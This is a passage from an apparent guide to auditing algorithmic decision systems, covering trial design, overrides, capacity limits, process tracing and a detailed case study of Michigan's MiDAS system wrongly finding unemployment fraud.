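Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question whether a trial that shows staff scores in half the cases can predict what happens when they see scores in every case. Because people like to decide consistently, a judge who gets scores for only some cases may keep to their usual method in all of them, but start relying on scores once every file includes one.

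In a simple version of their model, suppose the tool recommends detention in 30% of cases where the judge would otherwise release. The share of these recommendations that the judge follows rises linearly from 20% when almost no cases have scores to 60% when all do. In a trial with scores in half the cases, the judge follows 40% of them, so detention among cases with scores rises by 0.30 × 40%, or 12 points. In full use, the judge follows 60% and detention rises by 18 points, so the trial underestimates the effect by a third.

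Alert fatigue can cause the opposite error, making the trial overstate the effect of full use. Suppose the judge would follow the tool in 60% of disagreements if no cases carried a high-risk flag, and this rate falls by 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of cases that carry one. If half of all scores are high risk, flags appear on 25% of cases in the trial and 50% in full use. The trial then gives an increase of 15 points, while full use gives 12. Raji and Liu also model staff who lose trust after seeing the tool make mistakes.

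They propose randomising decision-makers as well as cases, so that some judges see scores in all their cases and others in none. When they simulated different arrangements with the Dane County data, the estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Because they built the behaviour they were warning about into the simulation, it shows how wrong a trial could be but not how wrong this one was. The data also included only 154 non-white women.

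Imai and colleagues had tested whether cases influenced one another and found no statistically significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test rearranged which cases had scores but kept the proportion at half, so it couldn't detect a response to the proportion. They are right about the test, but nobody has yet shown that the judge responded to the proportion. An auditor who can only randomise cases could vary it, for instance by showing scores in a quarter of cases one month and three-quarters the next.

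### Randomising staff or sites

Giving the tool to whole offices avoids that problem but leaves far fewer units to compare. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a US Department of Education trial of dropout warning systems in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. A lottery assigned about half the schools to adopt a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but similar rates of suspensions and low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

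Students at the same school resemble each other, so the trial's 38,000 students provide less information than 38,000 unrelated students would. The correction for repeated candidates in the Barcelona audit applies here too. With about 520 students per school and a similarity of 0.05, the variance is 27 times as large as it would be with unrelated students, and the trial is about as informative as one with 1,400 unrelated students. The schools also had considerable trouble putting the systems into practice, so the weak results may be due more to poor adoption than to the warnings themselves.

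If a region has 20 benefits offices, the auditor could pair offices with similar caseloads and toss a coin to decide which office in each pair gets the tool. The auditor should count every office in the group it was assigned to, even if its staff never open the tool. Dropping those offices would leave the most enthusiastic ones, which might have improved without the tool.

### Staggered rollouts and before-and-after comparisons

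An organisation that intends to give every office the tool can often still let a lottery set the order. Suppose three offices start in different quarters and find these numbers of upheld overpayments a month:

| Office | Starts in | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | April | 150 | 200 | 220 |
| South | July | 150 | 155 | 205 |
| East | October | 150 | 155 | 160 |

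In the second quarter, North gains 50 and the waiting offices gain 5, so the tool adds 45. In the third quarter, South gains 50 and East, which is still waiting, gains 5, again a difference of 45. But if the auditor compared South with North, which gained 20 as its staff learned to use the tool, the effect would appear to be only 30. The right comparison is with offices still waiting for the tool, and none remain once the last office starts using it.

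If the tool is already in use, the auditor may have to rely on old records. Suppose the benefits office went from 140 upheld overpayments a month to 200 after it adopted the model, while similar offices without a model went from 140 to 150. The increase was 60 at the first office and 10 at the others, so the auditor would estimate that the model added 50 a month. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 60 to the model.

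This assumes that the office would also have gained 10 without the model, and the auditor should check whether the offices' figures rose and fell together in the two years before the model was introduced. Even if they did, the comparison can't separate the model's effect from that of reforms introduced at the same time. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since the state introduced risk assessments in 2017, but the state was also moving away from cash bail.

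Raji and colleagues add that comparing outcomes before and after a launch only helps decide whether to keep or drop the system. To learn whether to fix the model, the instructions to staff or the help on offer, the auditor also needs to know how decisions changed.

### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

Perdomo and colleagues evaluated Wisconsin's dropout warnings without an experiment, by using the fact that the state turns a continuous score into labels:

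1. Each year, the state's software estimates every eighth-grader's chance of finishing high school on time.
2. It adds a margin of error, usually about 0.03, and labels a student high risk if the total is still below 0.785. For most students, the line therefore falls at a score of about 0.755.
3. The researchers took the 1,888 students within 0.01 of the line. Someone at 0.754 is very similar to someone at 0.756, but gets a different label.
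4. They fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

Students who just qualified as high risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate than those who just missed it, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to +11.6. Students who just qualified as moderate rather than low risk were 2.2 points more likely to graduate, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.1. Both estimates are in the hoped-for direction, but both intervals include zero. With about twice as many students near the cutoff, the interval around a 4.8-point difference would have just excluded zero.

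The predictions ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with under 70% of high-risk students. About two-thirds of districts logged in regularly to see the scores, but the study measured the effect of the label, not what counsellors did after seeing it. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to act, which would be a failure between score and decision. The help students received could also have been ineffective.

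The comparison applies only to students near the line, and a student with a 40% chance of graduating might respond quite differently. The comparison could also exaggerate the system's benefit if counsellors make time for students just inside the high-risk group by neglecting those just outside, because the gap between them would grow with no overall gain.

Perdomo and colleagues also compare the system with a cheaper alternative: directing help using only information about schools and districts. They calculate that this would raise graduation rates at least as much, assuming that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. So even if the warnings work, the state might not need a score for each student.

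At the benefits office, the auditor could compare claimants just above and just below each month's cut-off to see how an investigation affects them, for instance whether it causes them to fall behind with the rent. Every flagged claim is investigated, so the decision changes completely at the cut-off.

### When staff override the system

An **override** is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Overrides, which organisations often cite as a safeguard, help only if the staff's decisions are better than the recommendations they replace.

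Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in a large mid-Atlantic US city where bail judges see a risk score and a recommendation (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023). The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's summary of the work, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

Like the 2017 bail study in the previous section, Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate, relying on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random. They also estimated how defendants whom even lenient judges detained would have behaved, by extending the trend from stricter to more lenient judges. For example, if judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see 12% of those released misbehave, and judges who release 90% see 13%, then about 14% would be expected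 to misbehave if all were released.

On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. In a survey, the more skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, none of which the algorithm considered, while the less skilled put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Less skilled judges also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

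The result depends on extending the pattern correctly and on misconduct being the right measure of a good decision. The researchers got similar results when they extended the pattern in other ways and when they used several definitions of misconduct. But if a judge releases a risky defendant because detention would leave a child without a carer, the method counts this as poor prediction.

This finding seems to conflict with the Dane County study, in which Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that always following the formula would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge. Some of the formula's extra mistakes may come from its stricter cut-off rather than poorer predictions, since it recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge without it imposed cash bail in 25%. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in strictness by holding the release rate fixed. The cities,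 tools and judges also differed, so another court can't use either study to decide whether to trust its judges or its algorithm.

The benefits office doesn't allow overrides, but it could test them. Investigators would mark the flagged claims they'd prefer to drop, and the office would investigate a random half of those anyway. If 40% of that half were overpaid, the same rate as among all flagged claims, the investigators' choices are no better than chance. If only 10% were, letting investigators drop claims would spare many people an investigation and miss few overpayments.

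### Limited capacity and partial compliance

Even a good tool can have little effect if staff are too busy or people don't respond. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 100 people who might ask for a service. Each has a 10% chance of asking, or 60% after a prompt. Their need is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the algorithm ranks them perfectly by need. If the neediest 40 are prompted, on average 24 of them ask, along with 6 of the other 60.

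If the service has 40 places, 10 stay empty. Prompting 60 people would fill all 40 and raise the total need served from 21 to 26. If the service has only 10 places and fills them at random, people with little need take some of them. The best policy is then to prompt only 30 people, but reducing crowding in this way raises the need served only from 7.0 to 7.1, far less than the gain from filling the empty places.

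Chan and colleagues also simulated sepsis warnings using data from eight New York hospitals. Up to 40% fewer patients with sepsis got attention at commonly used thresholds than at the best one. A model with an AUC of 0.806 got attention for up to 22.8% more patients with sepsis than one with an AUC of 0.826, because it was more accurate at the thresholds that suited the hospitals' capacity. The simulations take staff responses as known, so they don't establish that patients would do better.

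A measured effect applies to the staffing level at which it was measured. The benefits office's 50 extra overpayments come from 500 investigations. If the budget falls to 300 investigations, the auditor shouldn't assume the gain will be 30, since the 300 highest-scoring claims may be easier for staff to find without the system.

### When users get used to a system

The people affected by a system also adapt. In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) tested whether personalised advertising works better. They recorded the adverts shown in the browsers of 244 paid volunteers. In the first week, they only collected adverts. In the second, they paired participants at random and swapped all their adverts, so each person saw those chosen for their partner. Over the two weeks, they collected more than 500,000 adverts and measured clicks and views, whether people recognised the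 adverts, and how interesting and representative people found them.

Targeted adverts did better, but participants began to get used to their partners' adverts within a week. A one-day test would probably have overstated the long-term value of targeting, and an audit of the advertising software alone would have missed the adjustment.

The study is a good model for measuring people's responses alongside a system's output, but it stopped after the second week, so we don't know how far the adjustment would have gone. Everyone's adverts changed at the same time, so something else about that week could have contributed. The swapped adverts had also been targeted, but at someone else, and untargeted ones might have done better or worse.

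### Why users' own estimates aren't enough

Asking staff whether a tool helps them would take much less work than measuring its effect. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation METR, compared programmers' estimates of AI's effect with measured times. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI.

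| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

On average, the programmers believed AI had reduced the time they needed by a fifth, but it had increased it by about a fifth. The 95% interval for the measured slowdown was 2% to 39%.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and found that those with AI took about 21% less time, though the confidence interval was wide. METR (2025) considered the programmers' poor judgement of their own speed a much more robust finding than the slowdown it measured. The tools in both trials are long out of date.

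METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, had a different problem because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for 10 programmers from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and by 4% for 47 new ones (−15% to +9%).

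Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so that it saves 25% on average. If the programmer keeps half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving will be only about 17%. METR thinks its estimates were probably too low for this reason. Randomising by programmer instead of by task would stop people from picking tasks, but even more programmers might refuse to join.

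It is better to run a comparison before a tool becomes routine. After two years with the model, investigators at the benefits office may have forgotten how to choose claims without it. The results of a month without the model would then reflect their lack of practice as well as the model's effect.

In a later survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Part of the difference may be real, since people use AI for low-value jobs they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as building a dashboard that few people need. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey. METR also looked at seven respondents who reported gains of ten times or more. It could see the public work of two of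 them, and judged that both were exaggerating.

Staff estimates are still useful for learning where a tool helps and what people do with the time it saves, but an auditor should test the size of the reported gain.

### When there is no comparison

Sometimes the auditor has nothing to compare the system with, because every office started using it on the same day, nobody kept the old records and managers won't switch it off for anyone. The auditor should then report what happened and say that the system's effect is unknown: "While using the system, the office found 200 overpayments a month that were upheld on appeal, and it wrongly judged 100 people. We don't know what either number would have been without the system."

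The auditor can still say that, for the system to be worthwhile, staff working without it would have to find fewer than 200 overpayments in 500 investigations. The random sample in the previous section showed that the model is far better than chance, but experienced staff probably are too, and the auditor can't say by how much. Asking former managers what the office used to find may narrow the range a little, though their memories are no more reliable than the programmers' estimates.

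Without a comparison, neither the auditor nor the office has grounds to say whether the system has an effect. If the contract is up for renewal, the auditor can recommend a short extension on condition that the office creates a comparison, for example by letting staff choose the claims in randomly selected weeks.

Some findings don't need a comparison. The 100 people wrongly judged each month are owed a correction and their money back, even if the office would have made just as many mistakes without the model.

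## Explaining how a result came about

An estimate of a system's effect doesn't explain how that effect came about. If the benefits office wrongly judges 60 more people a month with the model than without it, the cause could be the model, the instructions to investigators or the way the office treats missing documents. Each would need a different remedy. Often the auditor has only one organisation to study and nothing to compare it with, so the evidence has to come from the case itself.

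Social scientists call this **process tracing**: testing a causal explanation inside a single case by checking for the traces it should have left. It has five steps:

1. Describe the situation at several dates, using the stage map and the records.
2. Write down every plausible explanation of the change, including the ones that nobody in the office likes.
3. For each explanation, work out which documents, dates and sequences it should have left behind.
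4. Search for them, and for anything that would count against the favourite.
5. Adjust how likely each explanation is.

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) stresses the first step, because explaining a change requires good snapshots of the situation before and after it.

Take the earlier example of the 60% target, when wrong findings doubled from 50 to 100 a month, and suppose the target began in March. The auditor might start with three explanations:

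| Explanation | What it should have left | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| To meet the target, investigators recorded doubtful cases as overpaid | Staff knew of the target before findings rose | Findings rose first |
| A new version of the model flagged more complicated claims | The vendor installed it by March, and the extra mistakes are in newly flagged kinds of claim | Mistakes rose just as much in familiar kinds |
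| The appeal panel became more generous | The panel also overturned more of January's findings if it heard them after March | Only findings made since March fare worse |

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests for such evidence, which Collier adapts. A **hoop test** checks for something that must be there if the explanation is true. Failing the test nearly rules out the explanation, but passing it only means the explanation is still possible. A **smoking-gun test** checks for something that would be very surprising if the explanation were false. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, but not finding it weakens the explanation only slightly.

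A "straw in the wind" is weak evidence for or against an explanation. Collier's example is the guard dog in a Sherlock Holmes story that stayed quiet when a racehorse disappeared, which suggests it knew the thief. A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, but BetterEvaluation, a guide for evaluators, warns that such evidence is rare in practice.

Collier's 2019 addendum recommends treating the strength of a test as a matter of degree, using the probability methods that Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel, among others, have developed. These rest on Bayes' rule. If H is the explanation and E the evidence, the probability of H after finding E is

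P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

Suppose the auditor starts with even odds that the target caused the rise in wrong findings. The auditor runs a hoop test by checking whether staff knew about the target beforehand, and a smoking-gun test by looking for a message telling investigators to record doubtful cases as overpaid.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Probability after finding it | Probability after not finding it |
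|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff knew about the target before findings rose | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| A message to record doubtful cases as overpaid | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

If staff knew about the target but the auditor finds no message, the two findings nearly cancel out and the probability is 0.58. If staff knew and the auditor does find a message, it is 0.97. Both figures rest on the assumption that the two pieces of evidence are independent. Three emails repeating the same rumour are not independent, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

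The probabilities are judgements, so the auditor should write them down before searching and try other values. If a manager might have sent that message for an unrelated reason, so that its chance under the other explanations is 0.10 instead of 0.02, finding it raises the probability only to 0.75. Failing to find the message means little if the office has deleted its old mail. An auditor who can't defend particular numbers can still say in words which evidence would be surprising and why.

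Collier points out in the addendum that rival explanations sometimes work together. The target could have made investigators careless in the same month that the new model sent them harder cases, so proof that the target mattered doesn't rule out the model as a cause.

### How Michigan came to accuse people of fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. It replaced a 30-year-old mainframe, and its goals included better customer service, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). Until August 2015, it also decided that people had committed fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020):

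1. The software compared wages reported by employers with people's benefit claims and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post.
3. If no reply came in time, it recorded intentional fraud. Certain answers had the same result, even if the claimant wrote that the mistake was unintentional.
4. It demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
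5. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, it sent a demand for payment and then moved to intercept tax refunds. The agency could also take money from wages.

Some of the discrepancies weren't real. Employers reported wages by quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, MiDAS divided the total equally among the 13 weeks, as the District Court explained in a later ruling. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. The formula assigns $500 in wages to each week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming benefits.

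Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, received a notice stating that she earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. The agency demanded $4,706 and a penalty of $18,824. The formula would produce identical weekly wages, but so would a fixed salary. The employer's weekly payroll would settle which explanation is right.

One of several possible explanations for the false accusations is that the contractors built the software wrongly. If so, the software should have departed from the agency's instructions. But an agency witness testified that the agency alone controlled the "logic trees", the rules that led to a finding of fraud. The agency's former director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, testified that apart from occasional hiccups, the software "did what we thought it was to do". The explanation largely fails this hoop test.

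Another explanation is that nobody checked the computer. If that were all, cases that also went to an investigator should have come out right. The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| | Decided by computer | Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator |
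|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Human involvement may have helped, although the two groups of cases could have differed from the start. But a 44% reversal rate is still very high, which suggests that the rules were at fault. The District Court found that staff applied the same logic trees as the software, so an investigator also had to find fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement came from averaging quarterly wages.

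A reversal didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The state said that in most reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages when the employer wouldn't supply weekly figures. Those reversals show only that the state lacked proof. The often-quoted figure of 40,000 people falsely accused is close to the number of cases the computer decided, but some people had more than one case, and the state upheld 15% of the computer's findings.

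The rules were also a deliberate choice. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to average wages when neither the employer nor the claimant gave usable figures, and to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination". But CSG also recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. That document is close to conclusive evidence that someone had thought of human review.

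So many mistakes went uncorrected because the agency's notices were faulty. It mailed some questionnaires to old addresses and put others in online accounts that people no longer checked. Kristen Mendyk's letters came back as undeliverable, yet the state took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages.

The court record is limited as evidence because the judge was ruling on whether the case could proceed, and no trial tested these accounts. The four remaining claimants settled with the contractors for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

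### Who stopped it

Dates matter most when people disagree about what caused a change. Here is the sequence in Michigan:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | The state hires a company, FAST, to build the software |
| October 2013 | MiDAS opens |
| April 2014 | Moffet-Massey becomes director |
| About August 2015 | She has the agency switch off automatic fraud decisions |
| September 2015 | The US Department of Labor tells the agency that software may not decide fraud, and she disputes it |
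| November 2015 | The department formally finds a violation |
| February 2017 | The agency settles a federal lawsuit |
| August 2017 | The state completes its review and is refunding $20.8 million |
| October 2022 | The state agrees to pay $20 million in a second lawsuit |
| January 2024 | A court gives final approval |

If an outside order stopped the automatic decisions, it should have come before August 2015, but the known orders came later. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2021), the District Court said Moffet-Massey acted because staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the 2017 agreement as writing down practices that the agency had already adopted. That is the agency's own description, but it fits the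 dates.

Outside pressure may still have contributed, since the press had criticised MiDAS and the Department of Labor began its review around 2015. The 2020 court opinion also mentions a state audit published in June 2015, which could have prompted the switch-off. But the Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016) gives the audit's release date as February 2016, too late to have prompted it unless the auditors had shared their concerns earlier. The court may have meant a different report, which an auditor should check.

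Undoing the damage took much longer than stopping the automatic decisions. The state was still collecting money from Mendyk in July 2016. It agreed to suspend such collections only when it settled the federal suit. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the $20 million went to about 3,000 people. They were a small share of those whose fraud findings the state had reversed.

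### Six welfare systems compared

Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, uses process tracing to test a general theory that welfare systems combine support for people with control over them, and tend to drift towards control. Officials can count the money saved and the violations caught, and use the totals to defend a budget, but the crises that support prevents are much harder to count. Dedyaev compares the process to a ratchet because drift back towards support is rare and expensive.

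The study follows six systems, each at two or three dates, for a total of fourteen. At each date, Dedyaev codes six features from documents:

- whether the system does what its operators say it is for
- how well appeals work
- how firmly the law ties people's rights to the system
- where humans review its output, and whether they ever reject it
- which results the operators publicise
- who pays for false alarms, the state or the recipient

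This gives 84 codings, drawn from 52 documents.

| System | What Dedyaev found |
|---|---|
| New York, unemployment fraud detection | An emergency tool became permanent, and appeals got worse |
| Michigan, MiDAS | A system presented as support worked as control until outsiders forced a reversal |
| Illinois, Medicaid health plans | The law tied people more firmly to the plan the system assigned them |
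| Allegheny County, child welfare screening | Nine years of outside scrutiny changed none of the six features |
| Washington, help for young people leaving foster care | Two laws strengthened support |
| Los Angeles County, homelessness prevention | No drift towards control in four years |

Los Angeles is the negative case, chosen because drift could have happened there but didn't. California had spent $24 billion on homelessness in five years while the number of homeless people rose, so the county's programme was under pressure to show results. But the county uses its model only to offer help, so a false alarm gives someone help they may not have needed. Staff use the score as an input to their judgement, no law makes anyone's entitlement depend on it, and outside researchers evaluate the programme. Dedyaev considers the decisive factor to be who bears the consequences of errors.

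Dedyaev also strengthens the theory by saying in advance what would refute each part. For example, it would count against the ratchet if a system returned to support through ordinary management, without outside compulsion, or if officials publicised prevented harm as much as money saved.

Some of the tests are weaker than their names suggest. One "smoking gun" is New York's unsupported claim to have prevented $36 billion in fraud. The theory predicts such boasting, but agencies like to publicise large numbers anyway. If the chance of seeing a claim like this is 0.9 when the theory is true and 0.6 when it is false, finding one raises the theory's probability only from 0.5 to 0.6. Finding the claim also doesn't show that the boasting caused the drift.

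Dedyaev coded everything alone, using a published codebook to keep the coding consistent, but nobody has measured how often a second coder would agree. The documents are most detailed where a system ended in conflict, so changes that caused no conflict, including improvements, are easy to miss. A key experiment in Los Angeles is unpublished, which makes part of that coding provisional.

The sample can't show that drift is routine either. Three of the six systems moved, all towards control, but three moves would all go that way one time in eight even if both directions were equally likely. Dedyaev also chose each case because it illustrates part of the mechanism.

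The two Washington laws, passed in 2018 and 2022 through the ordinary legislative process, weaken the theory only a little. They show that a system can move further towards support without a scandal or a long lawsuit. But this system already leaned towards support, so they don't show that moving away from control is easy. They also expose a problem with the refutation test. Dedyaev counts legislation as outside intervention, so even an easily passed, uncontroversial law that reversed a controlling system would not refute the claim that only outsiders can reverse one.

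MiDAS is a more serious difficulty for Dedyaev's argument. Dedyaev contrasts the one administrative decision that started the automatic findings with the nine years of outside intervention needed to stop them. The court record suggests that one administrative decision also stopped them, after 22 months. Starting them wasn't that simple either, since development took more than two years and the whole system cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan, though most of what it did had nothing to do with fraud. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the agency could stop the practice quickly once its director decided to, but repairing the harm took years and outside intervention.

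Dedyaev also compares New York with Michigan to test whether crises cause the drift. The comparison fails because it assumes that both systems arose from the pandemic, but Michigan's MiDAS launched more than six years before the pandemic began.

The pandemic offers another test. In April 2020, the same Michigan agency gave the governor's office the choice of whether to pay quickly and risk overpayments, and auditors later estimated that it overpaid $3.9 billion, according to WKAR's *Auditor General's report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021). The agency shifted a long way towards support without a court order, although an emergency isn't routine politics. By 2023, auditors were criticising the agency for paying ineligible people and setting penalties too low, as WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties*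 (2023) reports. Dedyaev's theory predicts this kind of pressure towards control.

### Choosing cases and generalising from them

Within one organisation, the auditor has to choose which files to trace. The worst files are unusual by definition, and so are those that reach court. In the federal lawsuit over MiDAS, the evidence showed that the last four claimants had lost no ongoing benefits, only money the state collected later. An appeals court then ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that two agency supervisors were immune, because no earlier case had clearly established that such treatment was unlawful. Other people affected by the system may have had quite different experiences.

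For the benefits office, the auditor could draw 10 overturned findings at random and trace each one. The auditor should also trace some findings that the panel upheld. If investigators skipped the same checks in the upheld cases, skipping checks doesn't by itself explain the mistakes.

A negative case is useful only if the result could have happened there. Suppose one team had the same 60% target but made no more mistakes than before. If the team handles as many doubtful claims as the others, the auditor should find out what prevented the mistakes, perhaps a supervisor who reads every finding. If it handles only simple claims, the comparison is less useful because the team had little chance to make those mistakes.

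One traced case can establish that something happens, but not how often. Suppose an auditor picks 10 overturned findings at random, and the files show that investigators recorded a doubtful case as overpaid in all 10. The auditor can then be 95% confident that this happened in at least 74% of overturned findings (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). The auditor could not draw this conclusion from 10 files chosen because they looked suspicious.

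To apply an explanation to another organisation, the auditor should list the conditions it depended on and check for them there. In Michigan, these included averaged wages, a rule that treated silence as guilt, large penalties and notices that didn't arrive. An agency that averages wages but asks the employer for weekly figures before accusing anyone meets the first condition but avoids the worst result. Dedyaev similarly says that the study generalises a mechanism and its conditions, not a rate.

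### Interviews and observation

Documents seldom record the options people rejected or why they rejected them. In *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024), Wu argues that interviews and official papers collected after a system is finished tend to give a tidied-up account. Wu instead observed developers at a foundation's AI lab from October to December 2023 while they built software to summarise diplomatic conferences. Wu sat in on meetings, examined code and used interviews to check interpretations. Wu also kept notes of what people did separate from reflections on what it meant, as auditors should.

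The study covers one small lab and the people who build a system, not those who use it. Staff may also behave better while an auditor is watching, and nobody can observe a decision made two years ago. At the benefits office, the auditor might spend several weeks with different investigators, then compare those weeks with the logs from before the visit. If investigations take twice as long during the visit, the auditor is probably not seeing normal work.

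Interviews about past decisions work best with a specific file open. "Why did you record this one as overpaid?" gets a more useful answer than "How do you decide?" The auditor should ask for the interviewee's own account before showing them anyone else's, and ask what they knew on the day of the decision and what else they could have done.

Then the auditor should check the answers against the records. An agency witness in the Michigan case testified that an examiner had decided Mendyk's case. But the final steps were marked "batch" in the log, meaning that the software had taken them, and they occurred within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The claimants' memories needed checking too. Hyon Pak said he learned of his fraud findings in 2016, but someone had opened his online account in December 2014, on the day the agency posted them there.

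### Hindsight and the search for a culprit

Once people know the outcome, the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. Suppose staff at the benefits office send managers 20 warnings a year and 19 are false alarms. An auditor who reads only the one that preceded a disaster will think managers ignored something obvious. The remedy is to read all 20 and build a timeline of what each person knew on each date.

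In Michigan, Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer and former director, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". But he was a defendant, which gave him a reason to remember it that way. The court also couldn't establish which director he had warned. A colleague testified that the two of them had looked into complaints that the agency treated every overpayment as fraud, and had found no such tendency.

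Better evidence comes from figures that existed at the time, from which managers could have seen that something was wrong. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, and that even in cases that didn't involve fraud, judges sided with the agency only 21% of the time.

Looking for a culprit can also end an investigation too early. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state reassigned Moffet-Massey in January 2017. She had final authority over changes to MiDAS and defended automatic decisions even after switching them off. But she became director six months after the system opened, when most of it was already in place. The fraud rules were already in use under her predecessor, so replacing one director would not have been enough. A good check is whether another competent person in the same job, with the same information and targets,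 would probably have done the same.

Blaming "the system" is also a mistake if it hides the people who could have acted. The auditor should name the decisions and who had the authority to make them, and leave punishment to a court or an employer.

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), an accident investigation method developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, is designed to avoid this trap. It applies the ideas behind STPA, the hazard analysis described earlier, to a loss that has already happened. The investigator maps who controlled what and what feedback they received, then asks what each person or organisation was responsible for, what they did and why it made sense to them. In Michigan, this would soon lead the investigator to the returned letters. They were evidence that people had never received the agency's accusations, but nothing in the process made the agency stop collecting from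 them.

CAST is good at finding contributing causes that a search for one guilty person would miss, but it can produce a long list without showing which causes mattered most. An auditor can use CAST to generate explanations and then test them with process tracing. For example, if returned letters were a main reason mistakes went uncorrected, people whose letters came back should have appealed much less often than people whose letters arrived.

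## Judging whether the organisation responds to results

By this stage, the auditor knows what the system does to people and has tested explanations for it. What remains is whether the organisation would have found out by itself and done something about it. To be answerable to outcomes, it has to pass four checks:

| Check | Evidence to ask for | What the auditor finds at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
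| Does it record real results? | Dated complaints, appeals and repayments, linked by claim number | The appeal panel records its rulings, but in a separate database |
| Do the results reach someone with power over the system? | Minutes, monthly reports and the list of people who receive them | The manager's report shows 300 overpayments and no appeals |
| Does that person act? | Change logs, new instructions to staff, letters to the vendor, stopping rules | Nothing has changed since the 60% target began |
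| Does anyone check the effect of the action? | Results before and after the change, and a date for reviewing them | There is no action to check |

An organisation that fails the first check can't pass the others. Barcelona's employment agency, for example, doesn't systematically collect data on whom employers hire, so it has no results to send to anyone.

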